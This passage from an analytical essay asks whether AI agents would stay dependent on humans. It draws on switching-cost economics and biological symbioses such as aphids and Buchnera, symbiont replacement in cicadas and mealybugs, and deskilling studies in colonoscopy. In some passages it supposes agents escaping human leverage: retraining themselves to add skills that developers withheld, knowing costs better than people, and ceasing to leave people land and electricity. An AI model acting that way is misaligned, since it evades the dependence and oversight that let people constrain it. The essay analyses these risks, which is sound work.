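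Here the bargain and the later overcharge cancel out, and the customer pays 200 in total. Klemperer's shorter survey, *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), concludes that the two seldom cancel out so neatly and that switching costs usually raise sellers' profits. Leaving is even harder when the product also becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

If AI agents buy repairs from human crews, the switching cost gives the humans some bargaining power. With S at 300 and r at 10 per cent, the crews could charge up to 30 a year more than robots would cost before an agent left. They would have to act together, because a crew that raised its price alone would lose the work to another crew. Economists use the term hold-up for exploiting a partner's commitments to get better terms. Each price increase would bring the agent closer to leaving.

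People and firms that build their work around an AI service are locked-in customers too, and it may become harder for them to leave at the same time as AI agents come to need them less.

Customers can resist lock-in. Farrell and Klemperer mention American federal agencies that, in the late 1970s, used their purchasing to force mainframe makers to make their computers compatible with rivals' machines. They also note that a customer may pay to deal with a second supplier to make the first behave better. An AI agent could do either, by ordering equipment that both people and robots can repair, or by keeping a few robots at work so that its human crews know it has an alternative. Sellers can resist too. Klemperer recalls that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit, and humans might likewise keep parts of the power grid difficult for machines to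 work on. But that difficulty would burden customers, and rival operators would have a reason to remove it.

If a firm with many locked-in customers has to charge everyone the same price, it tends to set a high one, because it earns more from those customers than it would gain by attracting others. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. A new firm can then win customers who have not yet bought from anyone by charging slightly less, even if it is somewhat less efficient. It will find it much harder to win over the locked-in customers.

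LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) compares about 1,500 employees who joined in the year that premiums for comprehensive health cover rose with about 1,500 who had joined a year earlier. The two groups were almost identical demographically. The newcomers, who had no existing plan to keep, were much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan, which many of the earlier group already had and kept by default. Inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

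Newly made AI agents would resemble the new employees, because they have no sunk investments in human partners and nothing of their own to replace. They would still have to pay to start up, since a new data centre needs an initial outlay whether people or robots are to maintain it. But only the difference between the two outlays affects the choice. If both are 300, a saving of 1 a year from using robots is enough to make them the better option.

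A new model installed in an old data centre is not a new customer in this sense, because it takes over the site's halls, contracts and human crews, along with the cost of switching away from them. New construction weakens the tie to humans. If data-centre capacity doubles every two years, at least half of it is always less than two years old, and its builders could have chosen robots from the start without abandoning an earlier investment.

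### A switching cost that falls

AI progress also lowers S at the older sites. Much of the cost of replacing a repair crew comes from designing the robots, writing their software and working out procedures for rare faults, which AI agents may become able to do themselves. Treating S as fixed at 300 therefore overstates how long it would keep an agent dependent on human crews.

Suppose S starts at 300 and falls by a fifth each year, while the robots would save 20 every year, which is worth 200 at 10% interest. After two years S is 192, so under the simple rule the agent should switch. But an agent that expects S to keep falling should wait longer. Each year of delay loses it the 20 but lowers the price by a fifth of S and saves another tenth of S in interest. Waiting is worthwhile until three tenths of S is less than 20, which happens in the seventh year, when S drops below about 67.

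Progress can thus prolong the partnership, just as people put off buying a computer when they expect next year's model to be better and cheaper. In this example it more than triples the delay. The effect lasts only as long as prices keep falling quickly. If progress stopped when S had reached 192, the agent would switch immediately. The delay also shrinks if the robots would save more each year, as they probably would if the same progress made them more capable. With a saving of 60 a year, the agent would stop waiting once S fell below 200, in the second year.

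### An abrupt end

In the original example, with S at 300 and r at 10 per cent, the agent keeps all its human crews if robots would save it 29 a year and replaces them if robots would save it 31. As the saving rises from 5 to 29, the crews' hours and wages need not change, so their continued employment would be poor evidence that their position was secure. To judge how secure it was, people would have to track how much the robots cost and how much they could save, and the agent might know both figures much better than people did.

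The more sites differ, the more gradual the change would be across the economy. A remote hydroelectric plant built in the 1950s would probably cost more to hand over to robots than a data centre built last year. If costs vary like this, the first dismissals would give other crews some warning. But a thousand data centres with the same layout, run by copies of one model, could all cross the threshold in the same year.

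The crews could try to win the work back by accepting lower pay, but they would now have to undercut the robots' running costs by enough to cover the agent's cost of bringing people back. That cost would grow as former engineers retired or forgot their skills and nobody trained new ones.

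## Dependence that becomes irreversible in symbiosis

Even when switching costs are high, switching remains possible. Some organisms are tied more tightly to their partners because they cannot survive or reproduce without them, which biologists call obligate dependence. If AI agents came to depend on humans in this way, the duration premise would be safe, so it matters how such dependence arises and which partner becomes unable to leave.

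### How a bacterium loses the ability to live alone

Aphids drink plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids that animals need and cannot make. A bacterium called *Buchnera* makes these amino acids inside the aphid. The bacteria live in 60 to 80 huge cells, and mothers pass them to their eggs and embryos, according to *Genome sequence of the endocellular bacterial symbiont of aphids Buchnera sp. APS* (Shigenobu, Watanabe and colleagues, 2000). Neither partner can reproduce alone. Aphids acquired *Buchnera* about 150 million years ago, according to *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015), and almost all of the 5,000 aphid species still carry it.

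The bacterium's decline begins with how aphids inherit it. Each young aphid receives a small sample of its mother's bacteria, which have almost no chance to exchange genes with bacteria from other aphids. Copying DNA introduces errors, many of them slightly harmful. A large population always retains some bacteria without harmful errors, and these leave the most descendants, but in a small population they can all die out by chance. The survivors then have nowhere to get undamaged genes. Biologists call this irreversible buildup of errors Muller's ratchet.

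A standard formula shows why numbers matter so much. Suppose that each bacterium acquires U new harmful mutations per generation on average, and that each mutation cuts its reproduction by a fraction s. In a population of N, the number with no harmful mutations settles at about

N e^(−U/s).

With U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, about 0.7 per cent of the bacteria have no harmful mutations. That is roughly 6,700 in a population of a million but only 7 in a population of a thousand, and seven bacteria can easily die out by chance. If they do, the fittest remaining bacteria each carry one harmful mutation, and they can die out in the same way.

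The bacterium also loses genes it no longer uses. Inside an aphid cell, food is plentiful and conditions are steady, so a mutation that disables a gene for finding food does no harm. Later deletions then remove the disabled gene. Partner fidelity feedback slows the loss of genes that the aphid needs.

Meanwhile, the host takes over some of the symbiont's work. In the ancestors of our cells, many mitochondrial genes moved into the nucleus. According to *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import*, cells now make more than 95 per cent of mitochondrial proteins outside the mitochondria and import them. The same has happened to a lesser extent in sap-feeding insects. *How do bacterial endosymbionts work with so few genes?* (McCutcheon, Garber and colleagues, 2024) reports that some insects evolved new proteins for moving amino acids by duplicating older genes, and that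 some symbionts seem to need proteins made from bacterial genes that are now in the insect's genome.

Symbionts whose genomes have fewer than about 200,000 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) have no genes left for making their own membranes. The host probably supplies the membranes, though nobody knows quite how. Leprich, Aaron and colleagues (2026) found a clue when they mapped an entire mealybug cell in *A bacterial endosymbiont with a highly reduced genome*. About 53 per cent of the cell's mitochondria were touching the symbiont, and the contacts look like the junctions through which other parts of a cell pass each other fats.

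### How small the genomes get

*Buchnera* is a close relative of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can live on its own. *RNA polymerases in strict endosymbiont bacteria with extreme genome reduction* reports about 4,500 genes in *E. coli*, while KEGG's database entry *Buchnera aphidicola APS (Acyrthosiphon pisum)* (2000) lists 574 protein-coding genes for the *Buchnera* of pea aphids.

*Vidania*, a symbiont of the sap-feeding insects called planthoppers, has the smallest genomes of any bacteria, leaving aside organelles such as mitochondria. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, sequenced DNA from 149 planthopper species and found two *Vidania* strains with barely 50,000 base pairs each. The smallest genome biologists have designed for a bacterium that grows by itself in a rich broth is ten times as long.

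| Genome | Length in base pairs | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 4.6 million | about 4,500 |
| *Buchnera* in the pea aphid | 640,681 | 574 for proteins |
| *Vidania* in *Malenia bosnica* | 52,460 | 62 identified for proteins |
| *Vidania* in *Saccharosydne* | 50,141 | 68 identified for proteins |
| Human mitochondria | 16,569 | 37, of which 13 for proteins |

The two tiny *Vidania* genomes shrank independently, in insect lineages that separated about 263 million years ago, yet they kept nearly the same genes. Each bacterium can make only one amino acid for its host, whereas their common ancestor had genes for making seven. Michalik and colleagues found no clear case of *Vidania* or its companion symbiont *Sulcia* gaining a gene in that time.

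The rate of gene loss varies, however. *Genome sequence of the English grain aphid, Sitobion avenae and its endosymbiont* reports that the last common ancestor of living *Buchnera* strains had 616 protein genes and that its descendants have between 354 and 587, so some strains have lost very few since. Michalik and colleagues think that a heavily reduced symbiont loses further important genes mainly when another microbe supplies the same product, the host's diet makes it unnecessary, or the host acquires the ability to make it.

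Dependence on *Buchnera* also has drawbacks for aphids. The bacterium's proteins have decayed so much that they fail in hot conditions, which, according to *Extended genomes*, may limit where aphids can live. Bennett and Moran call this kind of partnership an "evolutionary rabbit hole". A host may stay in it permanently or die out with its failing symbiont, though some hosts have escaped by changing their diet or replacing the symbiont.

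### What predicts dependence

Aphids and planthoppers are extreme cases, and biologists may have studied them for that reason. In *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017) looked for general patterns in 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, worms, plants and fungi. They collected published experiments that compared hosts with and without their bacteria, and measured dependence as the drop in a host's growth, survival or reproduction when it lost them. Their statistics allowed for shared ancestry, so closely related species, such as aphids, did not count as fully independent cases.

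Hosts lost 52 per cent of their fitness without bacteria that they inherited from a parent, but only 21 per cent without bacteria that they picked up from their surroundings. They also lost more without bacteria that fed them (43 per cent) than without bacteria that defended them against enemies (28 per cent). The two effects compound, with hosts losing 61 per cent without inherited bacteria that fed them, but 19 per cent without bacteria that fed them and came from their surroundings.

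Among the 54 partnerships whose age was known, Fisher and colleagues found no significant link between a partnership's age and how much the host depended on it.

These are correlations, and the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent intervals for the effect of inheritance extend slightly past zero, although the difference remained when Fisher and colleagues used only experiments that counted offspring. There are also exceptions. The giant tubeworm of deep-sea vents cannot live without bacteria that each worm collects from the water, and aphids that inherit a defensive bacterium called *Regiella* do about as well without it. Experiments on defensive bacteria are harder to interpret because the result depends on how many enemies the experimenter exposes the host to.

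AI agents need a constant supply of electricity from human-run systems, so humans are more like suppliers of food than defenders against an occasional enemy. But an AI lineage doesn't inherit its human partners. A new copy can start work in a different country with a different repair crew, or eventually with none. Judging by the biological evidence, dependence is less likely to become permanent when each generation finds a supplier in its surroundings than when it inherits one.

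### Two younger organelles

Mitochondria and chloroplasts became parts of their host cells so long ago that the early stages are hard to reconstruct, but two younger cases help. The amoeba *Paulinella* feeds itself with a photosynthetic organelle that evolved separately from the chloroplasts of plants. In 2024, Coale and colleagues reported that the marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* has an organelle that turns nitrogen from the air into a form the cell can use. They named it the nitroplast.

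*Living together*, a 2026 review, explains that the nitroplast counts as an organelle rather than a bacterium living inside an alga because it divides in step with the cell and imports many proteins that the alga makes from its own genes. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* adds that the partners have evolved together for about 91 million years. The nitroplast's genome is still about 1.4 million base pairs long, more than twice the length of *Buchnera*'s, but it has lost the genes for producing oxygen by photosynthesis and for turning carbon dioxide into food.

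The nitroplast depends on its host alga much more than the alga depends on it. If researchers feed the alga nitrogen compounds in the laboratory, it can lose its nitroplast and survive. Nobody had grown the nitroplast by itself when *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* appeared in 2021. So even after 91 million years of symbiosis and the import of many proteins, the alga may still be able to live without its partner if it gets nitrogen compounds from another source.

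### A cell that lost its mitochondria

Even a very old symbiotic dependence can end. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells well over a billion years ago, and nearly every animal, plant, fungus and single-celled relative of theirs has mitochondria or shrunken remnants of them. In 2016, Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has neither.

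According to *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, electron microscopes had never shown anything like a mitochondrion in these cells, but researchers had overlooked small remnants in other species before. The team therefore sequenced the organism's genome and searched it for genes that any remnant would need, but found none. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, a 2023 study of its relatives, still counts it as the only organism conclusively shown to have lost the organelle completely, although the roughly 140 described species in its group may all have lost it.

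Its habitat made the first step possible, because a gut contains little oxygen and mitochondria need oxygen to do their usual job. Many organisms in such places have only remnants of mitochondria, some of which play no part in supplying energy. But the remnants do assemble iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to work. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* notes that this was the only manufacturing task found in every remnant that biologists had examined.

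An ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* then acquired bacterial genes for a different pathway, which makes the clusters in the main body of the cell. According to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, this probably happened before the mitochondrion disappeared, because the organism's closest relative has both the bacterial genes and a remnant of the mitochondrion. The ancestor seems to have had both pathways, perhaps for a very long time. Once the new pathway was making the clusters the cell needed, the cell could survive without the remnant.

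A biologist who examined that ancestor would have found its organelle still in place and might have wrongly concluded that the cell could not survive without it. Similarly, human crews who still have their jobs may look more secure than they are.

### Which partner cannot leave

*Monocercomonoides* survived the end of the partnership, but its mitochondria did not, having long since lost most of the genes they would have needed to live elsewhere. The alga and its nitroplast differ in the same way. A partner can become unable to leave by losing its own abilities or by adopting a way of life that requires another's. Aphids took the second route. Their ancestors could not make the missing amino acids either, but an animal with a more varied diet can get them from food. Aphids gave up those other sources when they specialised in sap.

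Hosts can also avoid irreversible dependence. *Thiotrophic bacterial symbiont induces polyphenism in giant ciliate host Zoothamnium niveum* notes that doing so has major evolutionary advantages in some partnerships, because conditions change and a partner may not always be worth having.

Nor does being inseparable imply that both sides gain. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled pairs that cannot live apart from the outset and asked whether they evolve to help or exploit each other. They write the host's fitness as

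e^(αs + δh),

where s is how much the symbiont provides, h is how much the host extracts through its own traits, and α and δ measure how much each matters to the host. A symbiont that takes more than it gives has a negative s. Suppose that α and δ are both 0.01, and that the symbiont evolves to s = −20 while the host evolves to h = 20. The host's fitness is then e^0 = 1, exactly what it was when both were zero. Both have changed a great deal, and the host is no better off.

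Lynch and colleagues often found such stalemates, and sometimes outright exploitation by the symbiont. Fast reproduction by the symbionts hindered cooperation, as in Sharp and Foster's model, and so did having many symbionts in each host cell and movement between hosts. Strict inheritance favoured cooperation, but only if the host population was large enough. AI agents run in many copies and move between customers, so if these results are a fair guide, the treatment premise would be in doubt even if agents always needed humans.

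### Whether AI systems could lose abilities for good

AI agents today need humans because they have never been able to run mines, factories and power grids. In this they are more like apprentices than like *Buchnera*, which lost abilities its ancestors had. Their dependence would become permanent like that of *Buchnera* only if something stopped them from acquiring the missing abilities or regaining any they lost.

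Muller's ratchet is unlikely to make AI agents' dependence irreversible, because it requires copying errors that nobody can correct. A computer can compare a copied model with the original file and copy it again if they differ. If a new version is worse at chemistry than the old one, its developers can go back to the old one or train the new one further, but *Buchnera* has no stored copy of its ancestor's genes to go back to. AI developers can also add skills from outside, by training a model on another model's output or giving it a new tool, while *Vidania* has apparently gained no genes in 263 million years.

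AI systems may still lose abilities in a weaker sense. A company that wants a cheaper model may drop knowledge its customers rarely use. If people always repaired the machines, developers would have little reason to train models to do it, and models might get worse at it from one version to the next. An archive is useful only while somebody has chips and software that can run its contents, and stored files decay if nobody maintains them. After a disaster that destroyed those chips and software, an AI lineage could be unable to recover some of its old abilities.

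But such losses would not necessarily tie AI agents to humans. A system that can no longer do chemistry can get help from another AI system that can. And if human developers left repair skills out of their models to keep them dependent, an agent with access to its own training could add those skills through training, and so could a rival company.

### Whether humans are losing skills

Humans fit the biological pattern better in one respect. Michalik and colleagues expect a symbiont to lose a function when another organism begins to supply it. Similarly, people stop practising skills when a machine does the work, and researchers call the resulting loss deskilling. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen.

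*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians did worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the AI software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. This six-point drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was not randomised, and a change in the season or in the kinds of patients could explain part of it.

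A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software, and counted how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent, which was no different from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

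The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not rule out deskilling. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate after the software could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 per cent, so a fall nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Training may also matter. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had first learned with AI.

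The evidence that AI erodes skills is thin and mixed, and even the Polish result would be far from irreversible, because a doctor who has become careless can recover the skill with practice. A society would lose a skill for good only if its last skilled workers retired without teaching anyone else and it had no record good enough to learn from.

Chip-making knowledge that engineers pass on through apprenticeship is more exposed to this kind of loss than some other skills because, like the genes of *Buchnera*, it exists in few places and each generation gets it from the one before. If a small group of engineers stops teaching a technique that nobody wrote down, their successors may have to rediscover it. Unlike bacteria, though, people can learn from strangers, read old manuals and experiment, and they could ask AI systems to teach them.

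People could also become dependent on AI without forgetting anything, as aphids became dependent by specialising in sap. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans and takes on three times as many patients without hiring more radiologists. Its radiologists may be as good as before, but if the AI stopped, there would be too few of them to read all the scans. The hospital would have to turn patients away until it had trained more staff, which takes years.

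Human dependence on AI agents does not make the agents need humans, and it weakens whatever bargaining power humans have from doing work the agents need. Power-station engineers can threaten to stop working for an AI agent that treats people badly, but the threat is less convincing if they can no longer run the station without that agent's help and their own town would lose its electricity too.

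## Insects that replaced symbionts they could not live without

An aphid that loses *Buchnera* has few or no offspring, and according to *Heritable symbiosis* this happens even when its food contains enough of the nutrients the bacterium would have made. Yet some aphids live without *Buchnera*, and the review *Unity Makes Strength* mentions cases in which yeasts inside the insect took over from it. Biologists call it symbiont replacement when a host loses a resident partner species and a new one takes over its function. If organisms can replace partners they need to survive, then need alone, however strong, does not make the duration premise true.

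### How one microbe takes over from another

A host that would die without its symbiont can't lose it before finding another, so the new symbiont usually has to arrive while the old one is still there. In the usual account, the old symbiont's genes decay and it supplies nutrients less well. A second microbe then infects the host, bringing working genes for making the same nutrients. While both are present, either can lose its copy of a gene as long as the other keeps one. *Molecular evidence for ongoing complementarity and horizontal gene transfer in endosymbiotic systems* describes two possible outcomes. Both microbes may become essential, each making what the other no longer can, or one may lose so many genes that it dies out.

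The aphid *Cinara cedri* is an example of the first outcome. It carries *Buchnera* and a second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*. In this aphid, *Buchnera* has lost several genes for making amino acids, but *Serratia* still has them, so the aphid now needs both.

A symbiont that makes few nutrients, and makes them poorly, is clearly the easiest to lose, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose the old and new symbionts both make the same n nutrients at first, and for each nutrient, one microbe's genes for making it eventually fail. If the genes that fail are the old symbiont's with probability q, independently for each nutrient, it ends up making none of them with probability qⁿ. With an even chance (q = 0.5), that is about 6 per cent for four nutrients and 0.1 per cent for ten. If the old symbiont's genes have decayed so much that q = 0.9, the figures are 66 and 35 per cent. Real genes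 don't fail independently, which would change the percentages but not which symbionts are easiest to lose.

Biologists rarely find a host in the middle of a replacement. The best example comes from spittlebugs, sap-feeding insects that usually carry the bacteria *Sulcia* and *Zinderia*. In one tribe of spittlebugs, the Philaenini, a relative of *Sodalis*, a bacterium found in tsetse flies, has replaced *Zinderia*. *Evolutionary replacement of obligate symbionts in an ancient and diverse insect lineage* reports at least one spittlebug species that has all three bacteria and may be in transition. In the Philaenini, the *Sodalis* relative lives in a different type of cell from the one that houses *Zinderia* in other spittlebugs, so it could probably have become established without first displacing *Zinderia*.

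Koga and Moran (2014), in *Swapping symbionts in spittlebugs*, describe such a swap as an escape from a symbiont with a decaying genome to one with a robust genome. Not every spittlebug has made the switch, as *Diversity and composition of the bacterial communities associated with the Australian spittlebugs* reports *Zinderia* in both species it examined.

### Cicadas and the fungi that used to kill them

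Cicadas feed on very dilute sap and inherit two bacteria that supply nutrients it lacks. *Sulcia* makes most of the essential amino acids, and *Hodgkinia* makes the other two, histidine and methionine, along with two vitamins. *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 219 insects from 24 Japanese species for both bacteria. All 24 species had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus, and microscope images of developing eggs indicated that mothers pass it on to their young.

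The closest relatives of these fungi are parasites called *Ophiocordyceps*, which kill cicadas underground, fill the body with a hard mass of fungal threads and grow a mushroom-like stalk out of it. By comparing the family trees of the cicadas and the fungi, Matsuura and colleagues inferred that a fungus replaced *Hodgkinia* at least three times and that one fungus replaced another at least three times, but they did not date these replacements. The true numbers could be higher, because the method finds the simplest history that fits both trees. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas Provides New Insights* also found that the two trees largely disagree, as one would expect if cicadas had repeatedly picked up new fungi.

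Young cicadas spend years in soil where these parasitic fungi live. Before an infection kills the insect, the fungus multiplies in its blood as yeast-like cells. Matsuura and colleagues speculate that the parasite became a partner after milder strains stayed at this stage and later got into the eggs.

The fungus from one species, *Meimuna opalifera*, still grows in a laboratory dish, which may mean it joined its host recently. It has about 7,000 genes, including those for making histidine and methionine, the two amino acids that *Hodgkinia* supplies in other cicadas. The researchers could not grow the fungi from the other five species they tried, so those fungi may already have lost the ability to live alone.

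None of the cicadas had both *Hodgkinia* and a fungus, so the overlap is an inference in this case. The inference is reasonable because a cicada feeding on such poor sap would probably die soon if it had neither.

*Hodgkinia* had itself replaced an older bacterium from *Zinderia*'s lineage. Some cicadas have therefore gone from one bacterium to another and then to a fungus, and a few lineages have gone on to a second fungus.

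### Bacteria that live inside other bacteria

A symbiont may be harder to replace when its work is closely interwoven with that of its host and other symbionts. Mealybugs are a good test of this. A bacterium called *Tremblaya* lives in their cells, and in the citrus mealybug another bacterium, *Moranella*, lives inside *Tremblaya*. The genes for making the insect's nutrients are scattered among all three. *Tremblaya* has lost part of the machinery that cells use to build proteins and apparently depends on *Moranella* for what is missing.

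*Repeated replacement of an intrabacterial symbiont in the tripartite nested mealybug symbiosis* (2016) compares the genomes of five mealybug species and their bacteria. The *Tremblaya* bacteria in these insects all descend from a single infection of an ancestral mealybug, but the bacteria living inside *Tremblaya* come from several lineages that arrived at different times, so the inner partner had been replaced more than once. A commentary published by the reviewing organisation Peer Community In describes it as surprising that so much interdependence had not prevented the replacements.

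The replacement bacteria took over much the same work as their predecessors. According to *Convergent patterns in the evolution of mealybug symbioses involving different intrabacterial symbionts*, in two mealybugs with unrelated inner bacteria, the partners divide the production of amino acids, vitamins and proteins in nearly the same way. The insects also kept genes they had acquired from other bacteria long before. The new bacterium could use arrangements that had evolved around the old one.

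Biologists estimate when each inner bacterium arrived partly from its genome length, because genomes shrink as a symbiosis ages. *Retention of an Endosymbiont for the Production of a Single Molecule* gives lengths from 0.35 to 3.7 million base pairs for the *Sodalis* relatives in mealybugs. It also describes a symbiont that the host keeps for one molecule, so a partner can do very little and still be indispensable if nothing else does the same thing.

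### Weevils, and replacements that make the host worse off

A bacterium called *Nardonella* infected an ancestor of the weevils about 125 million years ago. It makes tyrosine, an amino acid that weevils use to harden their outer skeleton. Several weevil lineages have since replaced it. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* dates its replacement by a *Sodalis* species in grain weevils to 20 million years ago.

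The genome of the weevils' newer symbiont is 4.51 million base pairs long and shows signs of decay. *Winding paths to simplicity* describes a *Sodalis* that does not depend on insects and has a genome of 4.7 million base pairs. If genome length is a good guide to age, the weevils' symbiont looks surprisingly young for its estimated 20 million years, so at least one of the two dating methods may be unreliable here.

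Weevils are another case where it is hard to say whether a host can live without its symbiont. In *Biological Role of Nardonella Endosymbiont in Its Weevil Host*, sweet potato weevils that had lost *Nardonella* still grew up and reproduced, though less well. But people have bred sweet potatoes to be nutritious and low in toxins. Losing *Nardonella* might be fatal to weevils living on the wild plants that the species originally ate.

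When an insect's old symbiont is useful but not essential, a new one can replace it before it decays. *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* reports that when researchers introduced *Sodalis* into grain beetles, it eliminated the beetles' ancient symbiont without bringing them any net benefit. In *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs*, laboratory strains of *E. coli* outcompeted a stinkbug's natural symbionts, although females carrying *E. coli* had fewer offspring. The microbe that colonises a host best displaces its competitors, even if they benefit the host more.

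### The rabbit hole

Bennett and Moran use the image of a rabbit hole to explain why a host should find it hard to escape even a bad symbiont. The symbiont accumulates mutations, some of which help it multiply at the host's expense. The host evolves to make up for the damage, which protects it in the short run but also allows the symbiont to lose more genes. Mao and Bennett (2020) write in *Symbiont replacements reset the co-evolutionary relationship between insects and their heritable bacteria* that a failing symbiont must either get direct support from its host or be replaced by a more capable one.

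A host also comes to depend on its symbiont for more than the service the symbiont first provided. *Buchnera* originally supplied aphids with nutrients, but it has been present in every generation for so long that aphids no longer develop normally without it.

National Geographic reports that the *Hodgkinia* of the 13-year cicada has split into at least 17 circles of DNA, and the genes for making the host's nutrients are spread among them. An egg that didn't receive one of the circles might lack something the young cicada needs.

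Replacing the symbiont interrupts the decline, but the new symbiont then begins to decay too. *Heritable symbiosis* describes replacements as rare compared with how often new host species form.

Nobody knows how often hosts die out because they can't replace a failing symbiont. A lineage that died out with its symbiont leaves no insects to sequence, and a fossil is unlikely to show which bacteria the insect carried. If a hundred lineages once had failing symbionts, and ten replaced them while ninety became extinct, a biologist today would find ten replacements and no failures. But most of these partnerships are many millions of years old, so the hosts that have them can't be dying out faster than new ones form. The four groups of insects show that replacement is possible, but they are weak evidence of how likely it is.

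### A new partner or an end to the need

The insects in all four groups replaced their old symbionts but still need what those symbionts made. A cicada with a fungus still depends on an organism inside its body for histidine, and a mealybug with a new inner bacterium needs the same amino acids as before.

An organism can also stop needing a symbiont instead of replacing it. Some leafhoppers in the subfamily Typhlocybinae may have lost their symbionts after switching from sap to the contents of leaf cells, which are presumably richer. Bacteria can start making what they used to receive. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on one another for amino acids. Under stress the partnership broke down, and bacteria that could grow alone replaced it. *Monocercomonoides*, the cell that lost its mitochondria,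 also acquired genes for making its own iron–sulphur clusters.

Some plants have switched fungal partners, and others get their nutrients without one. Most land plants get phosphorus from mycorrhizal fungi, and the oldest of these partnerships is with a single group of fungi. The ancestors of oaks and pines partnered with this group, but oaks and pines now partner mainly with other fungi. Cabbages and most of their relatives have no mycorrhizal partner and gather phosphorus with their own roots, while many carnivorous plants get nutrients from insects.

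Orchids complicate the distinction, because some changed partners as their needs grew. Orchids that photosynthesise live mainly with a group of fungi called rhizoctonias. Others have lost photosynthesis and get all their carbon from fungi, and *Symbiont switching and trophic mode shifts in Orchidaceae* finds that these mostly live with fungi that rot wood and leaves or that also exchange nutrients with trees. Across the orchid family tree, changes of partner and changes in feeding tend to occur together. The correlation doesn't show which came first, but orchids that came to need fungi more than their ancestors did evidently didn't become more dependent on the fungi their ancestors lived with.

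A partnership's stability also depends on how well each partner could do without the other. Grasso and colleagues suggest that the fungi now living with oaks and pines could probably feed on dead matter when they first joined plants, which may have made those early partnerships fragile. The partnerships may have become more stable as the fungi lost this ability. If that is right, AI agents are moving toward less stable partnerships, because they are gaining abilities.

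### Partial automation as overlap

In the comparison with AI, AI agents are the host and humans are the symbiont. AI agents will need electricity and working hardware for as long as they run on chips, but the dependence argument requires them to need humans. They would stop needing humans for repairs if they no longer needed repairs at all, or if robots did the repairs instead. The second case is like that of a cicada that no longer needs *Hodgkinia* because it has a fungus in its place.

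A data centre's operator could also reduce its need for repairs, whoever makes them, by installing a tenth more machines than it requires and leaving broken ones in their racks.

The insect cases suggest watching for overlap, when machines begin to do work that people are still doing. Overlap does not always end in replacement, because the outcome depends on how the work is divided. If robots in a power station change filters while people diagnose rare faults, each does something the other can't, and the station needs both, just as the aphid needs both *Buchnera* and *Serratia*. If the robots also learn to diagnose rare faults, the people become redundant. It would be useful to measure how long a site could run without human help, and to identify which undone tasks would stop it.

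The replacement may also be unexpected. *Ophiocordyceps* did not evolve to feed cicadas, and robots designed for warehouses or car factories might prove adaptable to repairing data centres. These robots could use much of what AI agents and their owners had provided for human crews, including doors, tools and manuals, as the mealybugs' new bacteria used arrangements that had evolved around the old ones.

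The analogy fails most seriously because AI developers can plan ahead and natural selection can't. Selection can't favour a microbe for being useful a thousand generations later. A developer can spend ten years on repair robots that save no money until they work, test them in one closed building, and then install them everywhere. Human crews at the other sites might never work alongside the robots before being replaced. Symbionts usually get worse at their jobs before they are replaced, but robots could replace crews that work as well as ever, just by becoming cheaper or more convenient.

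Planning can also go wrong. An owner might choose robots because they do well on routine repairs, which are easy to measure, and discover too late that they handle rare faults badly. The AI system would then be worse off than before, like the stinkbug with *E. coli*, but the crews would already have lost their jobs.

Humans, unlike symbionts, also have foresight. *Zinderia* could not recognise a competitor, but engineers who see a robot being tested can refuse to train it or ask for a law that keeps people in the control room. Humans also depend less on their partners than a symbiont does. A bacterium that can live only in one kind of insect dies out when the last of those insects loses it, whereas people lived without AI until recently, so losing their place as partners would not in itself kill them. But AI agents would no longer depend on people, and so would lose that reason to leave them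 the land and electricity they need.

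## Technological lock-in and human-built standards

AI agents that had replaced their human repair crews with robots might still run on alternating current, send messages over the internet and write to each other in English. Using these human-built standards would not necessarily tie the agents to people. Economists call it lock-in when a technology or standard stays in use because of past adoption, even where a better one exists. Lock-in supports the cost premise, since leaving a widely used standard is expensive, but it gives much less support to the need premise.

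### How an early lead becomes permanent

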